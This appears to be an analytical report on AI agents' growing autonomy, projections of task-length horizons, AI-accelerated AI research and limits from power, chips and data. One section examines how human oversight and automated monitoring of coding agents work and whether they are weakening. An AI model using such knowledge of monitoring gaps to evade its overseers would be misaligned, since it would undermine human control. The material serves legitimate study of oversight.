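Anthropic acknowledges that the first figure is human time and the second is the agent's running time. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, and the gap would disappear. The smooth rise in turn length is better evidence of an overhang, because it suggests that users were catching up with what existing models could do.

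OpenAI's data on its customers avoid the mismatch because they also measure tasks by how long a person would take. By May 2026, 70.2% of the individual Codex users in OpenAI's sample had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours. An AI model estimated these times, and a user counts after a single long request, so the percentages are weak evidence of how people use Codex on a typical day. They do show that many people will try giving it a full day's work.

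Delegating a task doesn't mean leaving it unsupervised, and OpenAI's researchers often had good reason to step in. In October, their agents finished slightly under half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. In METR's November tests, by contrast, the leading models had a 50% horizon of about a work week. The staff OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", The Rundown AI reported. On well-specified tasks with automatic scoring, people may well be granting much less autonomy than agents could handle. That gap looks far smaller on the less tidy work of a research laboratory, where agents often need the help they get when a person intervenes.

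### Is oversight vanishing or changing form?

People who think oversight is vanishing can point to how users treat permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. By June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without a permission request. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

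In August, Anthropic made automatic approval the default on most of its plans, with a second AI system screening each action. Users now get automatic approval without choosing it, so the rate of its use is no longer a good measure of how much they trust the agent.

People at Anthropic see very little of what its agents do. In September, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how it oversees them. Automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000, to human reviewers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while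 a person supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

The opposing view is that people have moved their attention to where it does more good. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are evidently still reading the plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction.

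More effort also seems to be going into a different kind of supervision. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, cites Anthropic's report on its own workforce, in which the share of agent sessions spent on managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months. Agents do much of the work in these sessions, so the figure does not mean that staff now spend 22% of their time on oversight. Neely also warns that this is one company's internal data.

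The rise in interruptions supports this view less than it first appears to. Anthropic classified 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

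Interruptions per turn can also rise while interruptions per hour fall, if turns get longer. Five interruptions in 100 one-minute turns amount to three per agent hour, while nine in 100 three-minute turns amount to 1.8. The median turn length in Claude Code hardly changed, so this matters little for everyday use, but it could matter a great deal for the longest runs.

Claude also stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic counts these stops as a form of oversight. They return control to a person, but only when the model recognises that it should ask, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

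Mitchell and colleagues raise a different problem for the optimistic reading, arguing that extended use of AI systems wears down the critical thinking that good oversight requires. If they are right, someone who has stopped approving individual steps may gradually become worse at noticing when to interrupt. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users shows no such decline so far, but the data cover only a few months and measure how often people step in, not how many serious mistakes they miss.

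Both views are partly right, because they concern different quantities. The form of oversight has changed, and not much is lost by removing a routine click that approves 97% of requests. But human attention per hour of agent work has almost certainly fallen among OpenAI's researchers, since they could not realistically have kept it constant while running time rose elevenfold. Counts of approvals and interruptions cannot show whether people now catch fewer of the mistakes that matter.

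### Beyond programmers and AI companies

OpenAI's staff use agents far more than its customers do. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 99.8% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) for OpenAI's employees, 63% for other organisations and 16.5% for individuals. At organisations outside OpenAI, only about 17% of active users of the two products used Codex, up from almost none in August 2025. A ratio of 3.1 or 5.7 agent hours per working hour is therefore far from typical, though OpenAI expects others to use agents as its staff do once cost, access and training no longer limit them.

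Agents are spreading quickly beyond software development. OpenAI's legal, finance and recruiting departments all began using Codex as their main AI tool around April 2026. At other organisations, the number of Codex users who are not developers grew 189-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, from a very small base. These figures don't measure how much people supervise the agents, and over a quarter of the work that OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding.

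The best evidence on supervision in other fields comes from Anthropic's API sample, in which Claude rated the autonomy of each tool call from 1 (following explicit instructions) to 10 (operating independently). Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2, and calls that moved hazardous chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9. Calls that monitored email for urgent business messages averaged 7.5, and calls that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6. People seem to direct agents more closely when a mistake could hurt someone than when it would only be a nuisance. Cryptocurrency trading, which averaged 7.7, fits this pattern less well, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

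These examples come from the extremes of the data, and no field outside software accounted for more than a few per cent of the calls. Lawyers, doctors and accountants may be slower than programmers to reduce their supervision, since their results are harder to check. Product defaults could still change their habits quickly. In October, Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so many office workers will start with a setting that programmers once had to turn on themselves.

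## Projecting the trend and checking the projection

METR's November estimate gives a projection its starting point: the leading agents have about an even chance of finishing a software task that would take a person 40 hours. If that length doubles every *d* months, then *m* months after November 2026 it will be:

*h* = 40 × 2^(*m* / *d*) hours

At the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest update, agents' time horizon doubles 3.33 times a year, which is about tenfold growth. It would reach about 400 hours in November 2027. The table also includes the average doubling time since 2019, which is seven months, and a slower case of 14 months. It counts a work year as 2,000 hours.

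| Doubling time | Growth per year | November 2027 | December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 400 hours | 5 million hours (2,500 work years) |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 130 hours | 17,000 hours (8 work years) |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 72 hours | 820 hours (5 months of work) |

After one year, the fastest and slowest cases differ by a factor of less than six. By the end of 2031, they differ by a factor of about 6,000, so a projection that far ahead depends mostly on the doubling time assumed. But even in the slowest case, where growth falls to about a quarter of its present pace, agents would go from a week of work to five months by then.

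An error in the starting value matters much less, since it only shifts every date by the same amount.

### What the choice of curve assumes

Projecting an exponential trend means assuming that each doubling will take as long as the last. Nothing about how agents work guarantees this, and the pace has already changed once. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

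On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less. Even infinitely many doublings would then take only 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months in total, so the curve would become vertical in November 2029. In practice, this would mean that the length of a task was no longer an obstacle.

Ajeya Cotra gave a reason to expect something like this on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can build different parts of a month-long project at the same time, and projects that take years of work nearly always break down into smaller ones. Once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might plan and assign the work on projects of any size while others carry it out. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so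 cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

A total can also look faster than exponential without any such change. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covered. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. A chart of the best agent from any company could bend upwards in the same way if a company that improves faster takes the lead.

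An S-shaped curve starts like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. The table compares an exponential with two logistic curves, the most common S-shape, with ceilings of 1,000 and 100,000 hours. All three pass through 40 hours in November 2026 and start by growing tenfold a year.

| Curve | November 2025 | November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1,000 hours | 4.15 hours | 40 hours | 294 hours | 806 hours |
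| Ceiling of 100,000 hours | 4.00 hours | 40 hours | 399 hours | 3,848 hours |
| No ceiling | 4.00 hours | 40 hours | 400 hours | 4,000 hours |

A year ago, the three curves differed by nine minutes. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, ran from under three hours to over twelve, so nobody could have measured precisely enough at the time to tell the curves apart. Even in November 2027, a reading of 294 hours would be hard to distinguish from one of 400. A ceiling becomes visible in the data only once agents are close to it, so anyone who predicts one earlier has to explain what will cause it.

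### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January, Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the figure would fall between 15 and 40. A few weeks later, she raised her guess to over 100 hours because of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR's November figure is at the top of her January range and far below her revised guess. Her January median was too low. Her revised guess now looks too high, because getting from 40 to 100 hours would take almost five months even at the fast rate. The comparison is slightly unfair to her, because she was guessing about tasks like those in the old suite and METR has since added more open-ended ones.

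A panel of forecasters made a similar mistake, but by being too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). The median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

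The median expert also gave a 50% chance that an AI would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028. Going from 3.1 hours in May to eight takes 1.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, an AI would get there around February 2027, and at 3.6 months, one would have done so in early October 2026. Unless growth has slowed sharply, the experts' date was years too late.

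Some forecasters argued in early 2026 that the fast growth was temporary. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results and training strengthens whatever led to success. At first this used a small share of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), so companies could multiply it without adding much to the total. Once the share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. These forecasters therefore expected the doubling time to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

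AI autonomy shows no sign of reaching its limits yet. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. With a seven-month doubling time, that would have grown to about 17 hours a year later, but METR measured about 40. The comparison is rough because the task suites differed, and a doubling time fitted to several years of models could hide a slowdown in the last few months. The forecast of a slowdown was wrong about the early part of its window, but it has another year to run, and the mechanism behind it could still take effect.

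Other forecasts were too fast. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within six months, which did not happen. A month later, a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said its overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The team had also accepted that such a detailed story was less likely to come true than a vague one.

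The AI Futures Project later reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events had moved roughly 65% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years after publication would take about three years and one month.

Even so, the group moved its forecasts earlier in the same update, because agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than its members had expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI counts as an Automated Coder if a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

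In this small sample, forecasts of test results for 2026 were mostly too low, while forecasts of how AI would change real workplaces predicted those changes too soon. This fits the large gap between METR's tests and people's actual jobs. It suggests that the 400 hours projected for 2027 is plausible as a test result, but that agents will manage much less on ordinary office work.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

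The main argument for a steeper trend is that AI now helps build AI. Better agents let researchers try more ideas each month, some of those ideas improve the next model, and that model speeds up research further. But a constant speed-up only shortens the doubling time, so the curve stays exponential. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if the speed-up keeps increasing.

Experts disagreed about this well before the latest evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reported on a July 2025 workshop. Some observers saw the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

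The most detailed evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

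METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

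When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

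Outsiders can assess the benchmark scores but have to take METR's word on what caused them and on how long the acceleration can last. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

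The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In the spring, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI was very unlikely to be making Anthropic's staff as productive as if they worked four times faster at everything.

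### How much faster researchers would have to work

To double the overall pace of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. Greenblatt models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, doubling the pace requires 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labour.

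Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a higher estimate: labour has to rise roughly tenfold to double the pace of AI progress. That progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, she estimates that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. She gives labour and compute equal weight, so labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She then raises the figure to roughly ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

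Other evidence points to smaller gains or covers only part of the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone would still have made researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

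Only METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), assigned people to models at random. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This supports one step in the feedback argument, that a newer model helps people do AI research faster than an older one does. But the experiment tested only one task, with a result that is easy to measure.

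Karthik Tadepalli (2026) accepts in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that research has accelerated, but disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, not the compute used for experiments. If labour and experiment compute both grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the resulting gain under Greenblatt's exponents. AI's share of the whole acceleration would then be 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

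Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no record of what the company bought. If he is right, the feedback loop depends on a steady supply of chips as well as on better agents, and a chip shortage would weaken it.

### The steps that AI cannot speed up

Sceptics of the feedback argument reply that the steps that are hardest to automate will come to take up most of the time. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents do 80 days of the work ten times as fast but can't help with the other 20. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast, and the unautomated steps take up 71% of the time instead of 20%. Even infinitely fast agents could not bring the project below 20 days, or five times the original speed.

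METR's findings suggest that such steps still exist. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. In a separate test of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks that a program can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

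The reply's weakness is that it treats the remaining 20 days as fixed. If the next model can also do half of that work ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days. Researchers can also change how they work, for example by trying ten easily tested ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Greenblatt's formula assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, while the 100-day example assumes that no amount of fast work can replace the slow steps. The truth probably lies between these extremes, and the redacted evidence might have shown where.

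If the sceptics are right, there is a limit to how much AI can speed up research, but progress continues. Research that settles at three times its old speed, for example, is still faster than research without AI. The sceptics' reply is therefore a good argument against a vertical curve but a weak argument for a plateau before 2032.

### Why one forecast is for 2027 and another for 2050

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In the spring, progress had been slower than the scenario predicted, but that comparison covered its predictions in general, while the new one covers only how much AI speeds up research.

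All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. This large revision depends heavily on METR's estimates, and therefore on evidence the public cannot see.

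The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a much broader milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify, a commercially available AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The panel also had to estimate whether more than half its members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

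The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree this century. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster's date was 2047. After accounting for the one-in-five chance that the panel doesn't agree this century, the experts' forecasts imply a chance of agreement of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions. A company could automate its own research years before AI beats nearly every lawyer, accountant and manager at an affordable price. The panel also answered six months before METR's report appeared. But part of the gap is real disagreement. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to set off an "intelligence explosion", with the broader milestone following soon afterwards. The panel, which puts that milestone in the middle of the century,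 must expect either slower research or a long delay before the rest of the economy catches up, perhaps because organisations change slowly.

Neither date is a forecast that capable autonomy will stop growing before the end of 2031. The experts who chose 2050 also expected agents to handle longer and longer software tasks through 2030, and they underestimated how quickly that would happen.

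## Checking power, chips, data and the speed of computation

People who forecast longer time horizons usually assume that companies can keep increasing the computing power they use to train models. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Growth that fast needs ever more electricity, chips and text, and people who expect AI progress to stall often expect one of these to run out.

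In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much power, how many chips and how much data one developer could obtain by 2030, and how large a training run these would support. It concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI also considered latency, the delay when chips exchange results, because it limits how much computation fits into a run of a few months.

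| Constraint | Largest training run, 2024 estimate (FLOP) | Years to get there from 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 gigawatts) | 1e28 to 3e29 | 2.9 to 5.0 |
| Power across several sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2e28 to 2e30 | 3.3 to 6.2 |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | 4.3 to 6.7 |
| Text and other data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 4.0 to 9.0 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | 6.4 to 8.6 |

The last column assumes fivefold growth a year. It starts from 1e26 FLOP because Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's models with less. At that rate, reaching 2e29 FLOP, which is 2,000 times as much, would take about 4.7 years, until the second half of 2031. A company that has already reached 1e27 would need only 3.3 years. The estimates for power, chips and data describe the supply in 2030, so a run in late 2031 would have somewhat more available.

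### Electricity

Epoch AI based its estimate of power demand on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needed up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in total. A training run of 2e29 FLOP takes 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy per operation, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's training did, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

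The United States generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023. It could spare six gigawatts, but delivering that much power to one place within a few years is difficult. Even energy-intensive plants such as aluminium smelters use about one gigawatt at most.

So far, the power capacity of AI data centres has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. It had projected about 30 gigawatts in the US by 2030, up from about 3 gigawatts in North America at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the world total reached about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. These figures cover different areas, but the world reached that capacity about five years before the date projected for the US alone.

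The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest sites are now close to one gigawatt. Growing from one gigawatt to the six needed for a 2e29 run takes 2.6 doublings, so at that rate a single site could have enough power in early 2029. It could happen a little later, because the 6-gigawatt figure assumes the more efficient chips of 2030. Much of this capacity is still only planned. Epoch AI projects that the US sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, will exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026.

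Developers who can't get enough power in one place could split a training run between several sites. Epoch AI has described how a 10-gigawatt run might use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. It also estimated that the infrastructure to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves. A company that can afford the chips can therefore probably also pay for a gas or solar plant if it orders the plant three to five years ahead, so electricity seems more likely to delay larger runs than to prevent them.

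### Chips

Researchers often count AI chips in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The 2024 analysis estimated that manufacturers could supply 100 million of these for a single training run by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

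Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, expected installed capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year. Five years at that rate would turn 20 million into about 1.3 billion. The report also estimated that a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's capacity while it lasted. The same share of 1.3 billion is 32 million. That is far below the central estimate of 100 million, but still enough for a run of about 3e29 FLOP, using the 2024 analysis's conversion.

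Recent supply has exceeded even the 2.3-fold projection. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. But supply is very uneven. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, China, which uses the company's own chips, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

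That largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If each H100 does 1e15 operations a second and the software keeps them busy 30% of the time, the site could complete a run of about 4e27 FLOP in 100 days. This is roughly 40 times the 1e26 that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. A shortage of chips doesn't currently keep those training runs small. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and may benefit more from using them that way.

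A 2e29 run would need a site about 50 times as large, or 5.7 doublings. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Power has doubled only every ten months, which implies that computing per watt improved by about 40% a year. At seven months per doubling, a site could be large enough for the run in spring 2030. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, would fall behind that trend. If capacity grows only as fast as Hyperion's schedule implies, the date moves to about the end of 2031.

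A different constraint, the growth of the world's chip supply, could appear sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and they have been adding capacity faster than everyone else. If their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Whether investors would pay that much depends on how much agents earn.

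Epoch AI expects growth to slow at that point rather than stop. Even if annual spending stopped rising, factories would keep adding to the stock of chips, each new generation would be better than the last, and companies could still train new models with the compute they had.

### How long construction takes, and who votes against it

In a separate analysis of waiting times at different levels of spending, Epoch AI also found that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Companies can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one or a new power plant two to three, and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five.

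Investors want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow down the whole sequence. Going from 1e26 to 2e29 FLOP takes 3.3 tenfold steps. If each step added a year, the increase would take about eight years instead of 4.7 and finish around the end of 2034. That estimate is pessimistic because the delay applies to a company's whole stock of chips, and a company can make its training runs grow faster than its stock for a year or two by devoting a larger share of its chips to them.

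There is little sign of this slowdown yet. Epoch AI expected it when OpenAI's compute stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending has since grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026. Some data centres have also gone up much faster than usual, including the first Colossus site, which took 122 days.

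Gigawatt-scale data centres now take about 2.1 years to build, but Epoch AI measures this from the start of construction, so the figure excludes the time needed to find land, obtain permits and win local support. Local support is becoming harder to win. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to CNBC's count, reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

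These votes impose a limit, but for now only a local one. A developer that loses in one town can apply in another, generate its own power, or build abroad, though each of these takes time. At the ten-month doubling pace, a one-year delay across the industry would leave the largest site with less than half the power it would otherwise have. State or national restrictions would be harder to avoid.

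### Text to train on

Language models learn first by predicting text that people have written, a stage called pretraining. An influential rule of thumb, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, says that a model makes the best use of its training compute if it sees about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Putting the two together:

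*C* = 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

Here *C* is the training compute and *N* is the number of parameters. For 1e26 FLOP, this gives about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. For 2e29 FLOP, it gives 41 trillion parameters and about 820 trillion tokens. The text needed grows only with the square root of compute, so a run 2,000 times as large needs about 45 times as much text.

The indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI expected it to be 50% larger by 2030. Much of it is too poor to use, but developers can train a model on good text several times, and images, audio and video might triple the supply. Epoch AI put the usable amount at between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need 820 trillion tokens, which is near the bottom of that range, so a developer restricted to human-made data could run out before reaching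 that scale if Epoch AI's less generous assumptions are correct.

Developers can reduce their need for human text by training on synthetic data, which is text written by other models, or by using more of their compute for reinforcement learning. A model can attempt a single mathematics problem thousands of times, and a program can mark each attempt, so the compute used on a problem can grow without anyone writing new text. *AI in 2030* concluded that this could keep training compute growing even if the supply of human data grew much more slowly. Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check. A shortage of text could therefore become a shortage of good tasks with reliable scores, which is harder to fix in law or management than in programming.

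Recent results give no sign that pretraining is running out of useful data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's version of this measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A severe data shortage should have slowed this decline.

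OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so training on more or better code could lower it without a similar gain on ordinary prose. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's own pretraining loss, which also declines over time. Two companies' curves are reasonable evidence that data had not stopped progress by late 2026, but they don't show how much unused text is left.

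### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Even a developer with enough power, chips and text would have to make all the chips work on one model. Training is a long series of updates. For each update, the chips process a batch of text and adjust every parameter so that the model predicts the text better. Each update builds on the previous one, so it can't start until that one is finished. Extra chips can speed up training only by dividing the work within an update.

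Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains the main ways to divide it:

- Each chip handles different text from the batch. The chips must combine their results before every update.
- Each chip handles different layers of the model and passes its output to the chip with the next layer.
- Each chip handles part of the matrices (large tables of numbers) within a layer. The chips must exchange results after every one or two multiplications.

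Developers combine these methods. The team that trained Falcon-180B split the text 64 ways, the layers eight ways and the matrices eight ways, so it used 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Some models contain separate "experts" that developers can place on different chips, but the chips must then exchange more data.

As the pieces get smaller, each chip does less arithmetic for each number it moves. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows takes about 2*d*³ operations but only 3*d*² reads and writes of memory. The chip therefore does about 2,000 operations per number moved when *d* is 3,000, but only 200 when *d* is 300. If the pieces are small enough, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

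Larger training runs force developers to split the work among chips into smaller pieces. A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much text and 100 times as much computation. If the batch size stays the same, each update takes ten times as much arithmetic, and ten times as many updates have to fit into the same three months. The developer then needs 100 times as many chips working on each update, and each chip does only a tenth as much work before it has to exchange results again.

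Epoch AI estimates that in a three-month run, chips start to lose much of their time waiting for data at around 2e28 FLOP. Training runs that grow fivefold a year from 1e26 FLOP would reach that scale in 3.3 years. Faster chips don't automatically raise the threshold. The H100 reaches it at a smaller scale than its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic improved more than its memory and connections did. The limit is one of cost, since a larger run is still possible for anyone willing to waste much of the hardware.

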